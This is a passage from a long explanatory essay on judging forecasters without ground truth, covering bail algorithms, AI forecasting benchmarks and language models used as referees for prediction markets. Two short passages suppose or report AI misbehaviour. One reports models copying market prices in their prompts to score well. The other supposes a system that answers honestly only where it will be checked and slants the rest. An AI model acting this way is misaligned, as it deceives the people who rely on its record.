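But the superforecasters' own prizes depended on what happened on June 30. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the organisers recruited this panel separately, which makes the experiment closer to a test of scoring people against a good stand-in for the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two panels have only each other to predict.

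The researchers had tried that arrangement in August 2020. Two teams, totaling 22 people with excellent records, estimated US Covid-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast was that a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year. Later research also found that banning large gatherings did relatively little. It found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. However, the teams had imagined a stricter order than most American ones.

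### When both panels make the same mistake

Nobody will ever know how many lives those policies would have saved, but the same forecasters also predicted total deaths, which anyone can check. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Actual deaths had reached almost 317,000 by late September. The payments did not reflect this error because they depended only on how close the two teams' forecasts were to each other, so a forecaster who privately expected 400,000 deaths would have lost money by saying so.

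In the paper's own model, a forecaster wants both to be right and to win the prize for matching the others, so the best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect the others to say. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, someone who believes 400,000 and expects the others to say 110,000 should report (400,000 + 3 × 110,000) / 4 = 182,500. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort, but a larger prize would also move this report closer to 110,000.

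The problem disappears in their model because they assume everyone's information is unbiased. In practice, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, and four of them had suspected the other team of bias. They put the average difference at only 15%.

Shared errors are common even among well-informed people. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects and finds that forecasters, on average, overestimated the treatments' effects. Two panels of such people could agree closely and both be too high. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, so a government choosing between policies could use the ranking. A court that needs to know whether a probability is above 50% would have more trouble, because a shared bias could move the estimate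 from one side of 50% to the other.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that reciprocal scoring also be used to judge forecasts of rare disasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters were asked to give their own forecasts and predict each other's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

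This result could mean that people who understand their opponents' arguments find the alarming ones unconvincing. It could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, so those with unusual opinions tend to be bad at guessing the average. If most participants gave low figures, they would have found the guessing easier even if they were wrong about extinction.

### Predicting a trusted researcher

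Another substitute for the truth is the verdict of one person everybody trusts. Forecasters predict what that person will conclude, and the person then investigates a few of the questions, chosen at random, much as in Abramowicz's predictocracy. In 2019 Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the project, and a companion post, *Part 2*, gives more detail.

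Van Nostrand picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, including one that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She added a claim about the book's overall reliability and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research. She had time to investigate eight claims, which she chose at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would investigate, so they had reason to take all of them seriously.

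The forecasters' average prediction scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from a website for casual work, did about as badly, though its members had less experience and put in less effort.

Consulting the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand and produced only about 72% as much information per unit of resources. The organisers suggested having forecasters predict 100 claims while she researched ten, but they would have to raise the rewards in proportion because each prediction would be less likely to count. They might save more by using fewer forecasters, since most of the information came from the first two predictions on each question.

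All these figures measure agreement with Van Nostrand. The calculation of benefits assumes that she was unbiased and treats her average estimate as the true answer. If she had wrongly dismissed a claim, a forecaster who predicted her mistake would have earned more than one who was right about the history. Her answers were consistent when she later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others, but a fixed prejudice about French industry would also have made them consistent.

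The forecasters may also have influenced the verdicts they were predicting. Van Nostrand read the sources they had collected, with their opinions removed, before she decided. The organisers acknowledge the risk of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and suggest repeating the experiment on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments. They also suggest asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of her verdicts. Someone who predicts her verdicts well but disagrees with them may know something she doesn't.

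Popularity is an even looser proxy. *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects* (2020) describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted how many upvotes small charitable projects would receive, on the theory that upvotes would reflect the projects' impact. But readers may upvote a useless project because its write-up is appealing, and the experiment was too small to show much, with ten forecasters and five published projects.

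A forecaster's record of agreeing with a trusted person is more useful when that person already has the authority to decide. If two companies have agreed to accept a senior arbitrator's ruling, a forecaster who can predict it may save them the cost of a hearing. The record shows how well the forecaster predicts the arbitrator's rulings, which is what the companies need to know.

### Why moral experts are hard to test

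People have no independent results to check a supposed moral expert's judgments against. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) explores what follows from this. As Viehoff also noted, people can check those judgments only against other moral judgments, either their own or those of people whose reliability is just as uncertain.

In the podcast interview *Are there moral experts*, McGrath treats moral expertise as no more suspicious in principle than other kinds, but hard to identify. She raises a puzzle for moral realists, who think moral questions have true answers. If they are right, some people should be better than others at finding those answers, yet it seems odd to adopt a moral view just because an expert holds it.

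*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead explains the oddness of moral deference by saying that people regard each other as equals on moral questions, and deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* objects that people aren't always equals, and that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can reasonably think they are better placed than their opponents to judge those questions. Their opponents will disagree, and forecasting scores can't settle which side is better placed.

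We could test moral advisers by looking at what happens to people who take their advice, but we would already need some view of what matters to decide whether things went well. If those people become lonely and bitter, that counts against the adviser, but the advice may have been right even though following it was hard on them. Advice may also make its followers happy at other people's expense.

Defenders of forecasters can reply that many moral disputes depend on facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* similarly distinguishes clashes of moral sensibility from disagreements about facts. Suppose two legislators disagree about assisted dying because one thinks relatives would pressure 10% of the patients who ask for it, and the other thinks 0.1%. A forecaster with a good record on similar policies could narrow that gap.

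The legislators can test how much a forecast would help settle their dispute. Before seeing one, each writes down the highest share of pressured patients they would accept. If both write 1%, a forecast well above or below that will settle the dispute. If one writes 5% and the other writes zero, a forecast of 2% will leave it unresolved.

A good factual record gives some reason to listen to a person's moral arguments. Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, says McGrath's working hypothesis is that people can acquire moral knowledge in the same ways as ordinary empirical knowledge. If so, habits that help forecasters, such as looking for evidence against their own views, may help with moral questions too. But nobody can measure how much they help, and a con artist also needs to predict people well. The record is therefore a poor reason to adopt a forecaster's values without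 hearing the arguments.

### The people a judge detains

Sometimes the decision itself prevents the answer from being revealed. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can find out whether the defendant commits a crime or fails to return to court, but a judge who detains the defendant never learns whether the defendant would have done either. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes how, in general, researchers can check predictions only against the outcomes that earlier decisions allowed to happen, and those outcomes are not a random sample.

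Power over bail can even improve a forecaster's record without improving their judgment. Suppose a forecaster without this power correctly gives each defendant a 30% chance of offending. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If they gain the power to detain and release only defendants with a 5% chance of offending, their expected score on those released falls below 0.05. If they also wrongly believe that everyone from a certain neighbourhood is dangerous, and detain them all, no outcome will ever show that the belief is wrong.

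Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with part of this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In a made-up example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit crimes. A stricter judge with a similar set of 100 releases 80, and 15 commit crimes. Researchers can use an algorithm to choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain as well. If six of those ten had offended, the algorithm would have released 80 people, of whom 12 offended, three fewer than the stricter judge's 15. The researchers know every outcome they need because the lenient judge released all 90.

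In one of the paper's simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities. In a later study, covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct.

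The simulated totals are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the algorithm would free some people whom judges had detained. To estimate how those people would have behaved, researchers have to rely on released defendants who resemble them on paper. If a judge detained someone for making threats in the courtroom that the file doesn't mention, the estimate of that person's risk will be too low. Kleinberg and colleagues still found large gains after allowing for such problems, but a simulation is weaker evidence than the results of letting an algorithm decide.

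### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even without formal power, a forecaster can make their track record less reliable as evidence by influencing the outcomes they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and they will panic if a famous forecaster puts the risk above 50%. Either 5% or 99% would then be an accurate forecast, because announcing it would make it the true probability. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for announcing 5% and 0.0099 for announcing 99%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster should expect a better score from announcing 99%, even though the resulting panic would almost certainly ruin the bank.

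Warnings can have the opposite effect and prevent what they predict. Suppose a school has an 80% chance of a measles outbreak, which falls to 10% if officials vaccinate the pupils. They will do so only if the public forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who says 80% will probably prevent the outbreak and should expect a Brier score of 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Saying 10% would be no better, because officials would do nothing and the outbreak would probably happen, so no single public forecast can be accurate here.

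The forecaster could instead give two probabilities, 80% without vaccination and 10% with it. Organisers can score the one that applies, but if officials always vaccinate after a warning, nobody will find out whether the 80% was right. Sealed forecasts, which nobody sees until afterwards, avoid this problem for tournament volunteers, but not for a forecaster who makes decisions, because the decision reveals the forecast.

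### Keeping a decider's record honest

An institution that lets forecasters decide cases has to create its own evidence of their accuracy. One way is to choose some finished cases at random and pay an independent investigator to spend days on what the decider settled in an hour. If the investigator finds ten mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. With 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. The decider must not know beforehand which cases the investigator will examine, just as Gooen's forecasters didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would research. Audits work only where more effort uncovers more facts. If the investigator has only the file the decider had, the audit just measures whether the two agree.

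No investigator can uncover what a detained person would have done if released, so to test a bail algorithm, a court would have to release some people it would otherwise detain. It could limit this to borderline cases. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 1,000 people a year whom it gives a 35% chance of offending, and the court releases 50 of them at random. About 18 will offend if the algorithm is right, but only seven or eight will if their true risk is 15%, and the court will then have good evidence that it is detaining people needlessly. Some of the 50 may hurt someone, so a court could reasonably exclude anyone accused of serious violence.

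Testing an arbitrator on hidden cases with known answers carries less risk. Organisers could mix into an arbitrator's real shipping disputes some cases where security footage shows who damaged the goods. They would withhold the footage and make the arbitrator's answers in those cases non-binding. Someone who is wrong 5% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 60 such cases without a mistake. The test fails if the arbitrator can recognise the planted cases and takes more care with them. Disputes with footage may also be easier than the rest, so a good result on them could overstate the arbitrator's accuracy.

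The institution should also leave a share of decisions to other people, and assign those cases at random so that nobody gets only the easy ones. The bail research was possible because many judges with different habits handled similar defendants. If a court gave every bail decision to one algorithm, later researchers could not make the same comparison. Judges would need to decide their share without seeing the algorithm's forecasts, or their decisions would gradually resemble the algorithm's.

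The rewards for a good audit also need careful design. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment's public site could reward people for reporting something other than their best forecast, and says that recruiting the top 2% as superforecasters distorts incentives further. Suppose several arbitrators compete for one permanent post by judging ten hidden cases, and in each case one side's claim has a 90% chance of being true. An arbitrator who says 100% every time has a 35% chance of a perfect score, which would beat every rival who honestly said 90%. Setting a pass mark in advance, and using enough cases that luck matters little, would remove most of the reason to gamble.

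## How accurate AI forecasters are, and on which questions

An AI forecaster could work through thousands of hidden test cases in the time a human arbitrator needs for a few. But so far, AI systems' track records come almost entirely from questions about the near future. By December 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate on those questions as the best human forecasters.

Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that organises their research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026)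 that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, a system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes overconfident or apply probability incorrectly.

### The comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench, the institute's public leaderboard, uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly published figures such as share prices and interest rates. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites, and many are about one-off events.

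The leaderboard converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. In autumn 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. The typical superforecaster's lead over the best AI systems was only about 0.0006 in Brier score.

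In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. A test with too few questions can miss a real difference, so these results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. But many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

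The human forecasts also date from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions, and the institute warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to play down the result, but the institute's own caveats support the complaint that the forecasts are old. The complaint about teamwork matters less for a single arbitrator, who also works alone and decides once.

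### Professionals against bots

To avoid relying on old human forecasts, the forecasting site Metaculus gives ten professional forecasters and many AI bots the same new questions. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on other questions.

The result is a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/h, where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the humans gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean on a question where the professionals gave 80% to the right answer.

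| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the teams were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. A real difference could still exist. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so where the professionals gave 80%, the bots' equivalent could have been from 76% to 82%.

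Professional forecasters have lost most of the lead they held over AI in Metaculus' 2025 tournaments. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' tournaments as evidence that professionals were beating AI "by a large margin", which fairly described the 2025 results.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

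Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of bot. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the combination scored −12.08, so a court that bought an AI forecaster without checking its record could easily get a poor one.

It is still uncertain whether AI will pull ahead of the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical questions, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The near-equality in 2026 fits their view, but it would also occur if AI were on its way to a clear lead. Alexander expected the answer to become clear within two years.

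### The Metaculus Cup and company earnings

In early July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian article written by an AI agent, reports that a system from the London company Mantic finished ahead of all 676 human entrants.

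The article's headline calls those people superforecasters, but anyone can enter. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) cites a Metaculus engineer's warning about an earlier Cup, which had only 60 questions and mostly amateur contestants. Luck also affects the rankings. Only two of the people in the spring top ten ranked that high again partway through the summer. On August 20, Mantic's system was fifth, behind two humans and two other bots. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

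AI may have its clearest advantage in finance, where data are plentiful. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared company earnings forecasts from the start-up Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI was more accurate in 40 of 50 cases. Coin tosses would match that record less than once in 80,000 attempts. The real odds are less extreme because companies' results often move together, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. In July, Alexander judged the best bots and humans too close to rank, but guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better elsewhere. A dispute between two former business partners, with few documents and no comparable cases, has little in common with an earnings forecast.

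### Copying the market

Forecasters can also score well by repeating other people's predictions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the most accurate language model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.101. But Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team as saying that several models copied market prices when the prices were in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

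If accuracy is the only goal, copying a market's prices is sensible. Anyone who does so should expect the same Brier score as the market, even if they know nothing about the subject. But a record that came from copying would be no evidence that a system could answer a question nobody runs a market on, such as whether a particular crate was already cracked when it reached a warehouse.

Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the newer leaders are forecasting independently. It points to a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and, according to its own output, "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one of them. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions, citing September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened,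 but moving from 92% to 100%, for example, improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so one such success is very little evidence that they forecast better than the market.

Copying betting prices probably doesn't explain all of AI's progress. By July, seventeen AI entries ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard that used only dataset questions, many of which have no betting price. Organisers could test this further by giving each system similar market questions with and without access to prices, and measuring how much its accuracy falls without them.

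### Conditional and causal questions

AI has a weaker record on questions about what would happen if someone acted differently. About a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Alexander reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what was being asked. The experts he consulted, who were working on a new test, expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person.

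Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a relief bill can look harmful because legislators usually pass it when the economy is bad. An AI forecaster could correct for this by forecasting outcomes with and without the bill, separately for good and bad economies. With ten yes-or-no factors, it would have to consider 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would be impractical for a human panel but only somewhat more expensive for an AI. The answer would still be wrong if the list left out an important factor. Alexander says that at least one company does something similar, but that no studies show how well it works.

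Nobody can rerun history to check an AI's answers to causal questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which its researchers had already tested AI forecasts. They can ask the same AI system ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the games and measure how much accuracy it loses from each type of question to the next. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the loss would be different in the real world, but this is only an assumption. Success at Freeciv would therefore be weak grounds for letting an AI decide whether a worker would have stayed healthy if one employer had supplied face masks.

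### Forecasting as a source of AI opinions

AI companies mostly train chatbots to avoid taking sides on controversial questions. Alexander finds this disappointing, but worries that if AI systems gave opinions, the opinions would be those of technology companies, governments or online mobs. In July 2026, he suggested that forecasting could become "the opinion layer of AI". People would certify a method of answering questions because it made the best predictions on a benchmark, then let AI systems apply it to questions people disagree about.

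On this plan, an AI might forecast a recession under one candidate and a boom under the other, but would leave the choice to the voter. If someone asked whether to marry their partner, it might read the couple's messages and estimate an 85% chance of divorce within five years. The attraction is that people with opposing politics could agree on the method beforehand, because they could all check the AI's past predictions.

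Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. The AI forecasts come with explanations, so readers who disagree with a forecast can at least look for mistakes in the reasoning.

Alexander also asked two AI forecasters about a treaty that his movement is putting money and effort into. Under it, the United States and China would slow AI development and use cryptography to verify what happens in data centres. FutureSearch's system gave such a treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment but kept his hopes, deciding that the question was probably unlike those the systems were good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an article predicting that other people would stubbornly ignore AI forecasts.

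A good average can hide a weak subject, and superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about AI policy. One system has an average Brier score of 0.10 on the other 980 questions and 0.40 on those 20, for an overall average of 0.106. If a certificate went to the system with the best overall average, a rival that scores 0.11 on every subject would not get it, although its errors on AI policy are far smaller.

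But anyone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast by saying that the question is unusual. To prevent this, the certificate could list the kinds of question it covers, with a separate score for each, and users could check the list before seeing the forecast. The certificate probably wouldn't cover the treaty, because nobody has a large set of similar proposals with known outcomes. For the same reason, it would leave out many of the controversies on which Alexander would like AI to have opinions. He doubts, for example, that AI forecasters would predict the effects of mass immigration on Western society over many decades better than the smart people his readers already trust.

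A certificate would also give little protection against deliberate bias. A company could build a system that forecasts honestly whenever the outcome will become public and slants its other answers. Alexander would use prediction markets to resolve disagreements between AI systems, since a biased system should lose money. But bets also need a known outcome, so the market would be no better than the benchmark at exposing bias on questions that nobody can settle.

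Even if 1% was the right probability for the treaty, Alexander's movement could still have been right to pursue it. Suppose its campaign raised the chance from 0.5% to 1%, and the treaty would prevent a disaster otherwise certain to kill a million people. The campaign would save 5,000 lives on average. To decide whether to fund it, the movement would need to know what else the money could do and how much the campaign would change the treaty's chances, which is a causal question.

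## AI models as judges of disputed bets, arbitrations and court cases

Every forecasting score depends on someone's ruling about what happened. The ruling is usually easy, but it was hard in one 2025 case, when Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he was wearing, but *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) explains that some traders called it a suit, while others objected that it lacked features such as a tie or a matching set. The market had more than $200 million in trades, and the final ruling was "no". A forecaster who had given "yes" a 90% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible.

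### Traders who rule on bets

Forecasters already act as judges in prediction markets. Polymarket lets holders of the UMA token, many of whom also bet on the site, decide disputed outcomes.

The process starts when someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), others then have between two hours and two days to challenge the proposal, which stands if nobody does. If a challenge leads to a vote, token holders submit their votes secretly and reveal them afterwards, which takes two to four days. Votes count in proportion to tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens has as much say as 100 people with 100 each.

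In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of these voters. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that at least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the result. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, published by Gensyn, which is developing a rival system, puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 in a year. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half the voting power.

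These figures don't show how often a conflicted vote changed a result. Gensyn adds that the nine biggest wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in. But they held almost half the voting power, so they would usually win whether or not their owners voted honestly.

The incentive to vote dishonestly can be strong, though. Suppose a voter knows the right answer is no, but will make $50,000 on their bets if the ruling is yes. Voting with the losing side would cost them $500 in tokens. Voting yes makes money on average if there is more than about a 1% chance that their vote will decide the result. Gensyn says one holder with over a quarter of UMA's tokens forced a "yes" on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, with no evidence that a deal existed. A quarter of all tokens can be a majority of the votes if fewer than half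 the tokens are used to vote.

A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This defence has some force, because people who follow a subject closely enough to rule on it are also likely to bet on it. However, if a voter was right in 99 of 100 disputes in which they had no stake, that record would be excellent evidence of their accuracy but almost no evidence of how they would vote with $50,000 at stake.

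Accuracy and independence are therefore separate qualifications, and a judge needs both. UMA's accuracy requirement for approved proposers tests only accuracy. Courts can remove a judge who has a stake in the case, but UMA would struggle to exclude voters with a stake because they are anonymous and can keep their tokens in one wallet and their bets in another.

### Language models as referees

A language model holds no bets on the contracts it judges. To test whether models could replace the token vote, Wen and colleagues had five of them search the web and settle 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had already reached a final ruling. They took each model's majority answer from three attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the UMA ruling 89.6% of the time, and Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it almost as often. Two versions of GPT-4o matched it 78% and 71% of the time.

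The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but nothing else kept them from finding the published result. Some of the agreement may come from models looking up the answer.

Models did much worse at predicting which contracts would end in dispute. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This may not mean that judging and forecasting are different skills, because the models could search the web when judging but saw only the rules when forecasting, and the rules may contain few clues. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) examines 529,408 markets, of which 0.31% ended in dispute. Reviewing the 5% that looked riskiest from their launch text would have caught only 27% of the disputes.

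If UMA's voters have conflicts of interest, it is also unclear whether agreeing with them shows that a model is accurate. Suppose the voters get 10 of 100 yes-or-no disputes wrong, and a model agrees with them in 90. The model is right all 100 times if it disagrees only with the voters' ten mistakes, but only 80 times if it repeats those mistakes and disagrees with ten correct rulings. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 contracts, and independent investigators could learn more by studying those 27 than by counting the other 232.

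Kota used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a rival exchange whose own staff settle its markets, to avoid relying on UMA's voters. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model received the same ten or fewer news sources on each question and had to say whether the event had happened. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. Always answering no would have been right 59% of the time.

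| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |

Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority should be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. One question was whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. All three models found figures that added up to about $825 billion. The bill had become law, but they answered no because no source confirmed this. On another question, the sources were old forecasts of a share index, and the models treated the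 lack of later figures as evidence that the index had never reached the target.

Kota's data don't support the paper's explanation that the debates did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. After reading each other's arguments, models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of two. The debating system got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority vote, so most of the gap must have existed before any model saw another's argument. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against letting AI judges deliberate.

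The most useful finding is that the models' agreement and confidence can help decide when to call a human. When the three models disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When they agreed and their average confidence was above the median, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A market could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people. However, the 12 or so mistakes among the automatic rulings would be the hardest to notice, because the models agreed and were confident.

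Kota also separates this task from forecasting, because a referee has to check evidence about a past event against the wording of a rule. So although AI systems nearly match the best human forecasters, this is only indirect evidence that they would referee well. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but only a test on disputes would show whether they do.

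### Choosing the judge before the bet

The political economist Andrew Hall argues for fixing the AI judge in advance in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Each contract would specify the exact version of the model, its instructions and its sources, and a blockchain would store them so nobody could change them later. Traders who disliked the arrangement could choose not to trade. The model would own no tokens, and nobody could bribe it.

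Hall advises blockchain projects and works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. Gensyn makes a similar case and is building such a system. Both would benefit if markets adopted the idea, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but says the mistakes only need to be predictable, because traders can allow for them when deciding what to pay. This is a good answer for people who choose to bet, but a tenant facing eviction has no similar way to make up for a judge that tends to misread leases, so a court would still need an accurate model.

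Even a market needs a way to overturn an AI judge's answer. Gensyn would let token holders do this, but only with a large majority. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and overturning its answer takes 95% of the votes. A cheat would need that many votes to replace a right answer with a wrong one, but just over 5% to block the correction of a mistake in their favour. Gensyn calculates that the best threshold equals the model's accuracy, because a lower one makes right answers too easy to overturn and a higher one makes wrong answers too easy to protect.

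If the model were as accurate as Kota's best system (83%), the threshold would also be 83%, and anyone with more than 17% of the votes could block the correction of a mistake. The holder in the minerals dispute would have had enough votes to do so. Disputed contracts are also likely to be harder than average, so the model's error rate on them could be higher than 17%.

Locking the model doesn't protect its sources either. In April 2026, a bet on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor. A model that had to use that sensor would have given the same ruling. Publishing the model and its instructions would also let a cheat test different stories on it before planting one that produced the wrong answer.

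### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an "AI arbitrator" (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents, without live witnesses. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*.

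The name of the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is misleading, because a human still makes the award. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the steps.

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. They submit their claims and evidence, and check that the AI has summarised them correctly.
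3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award.

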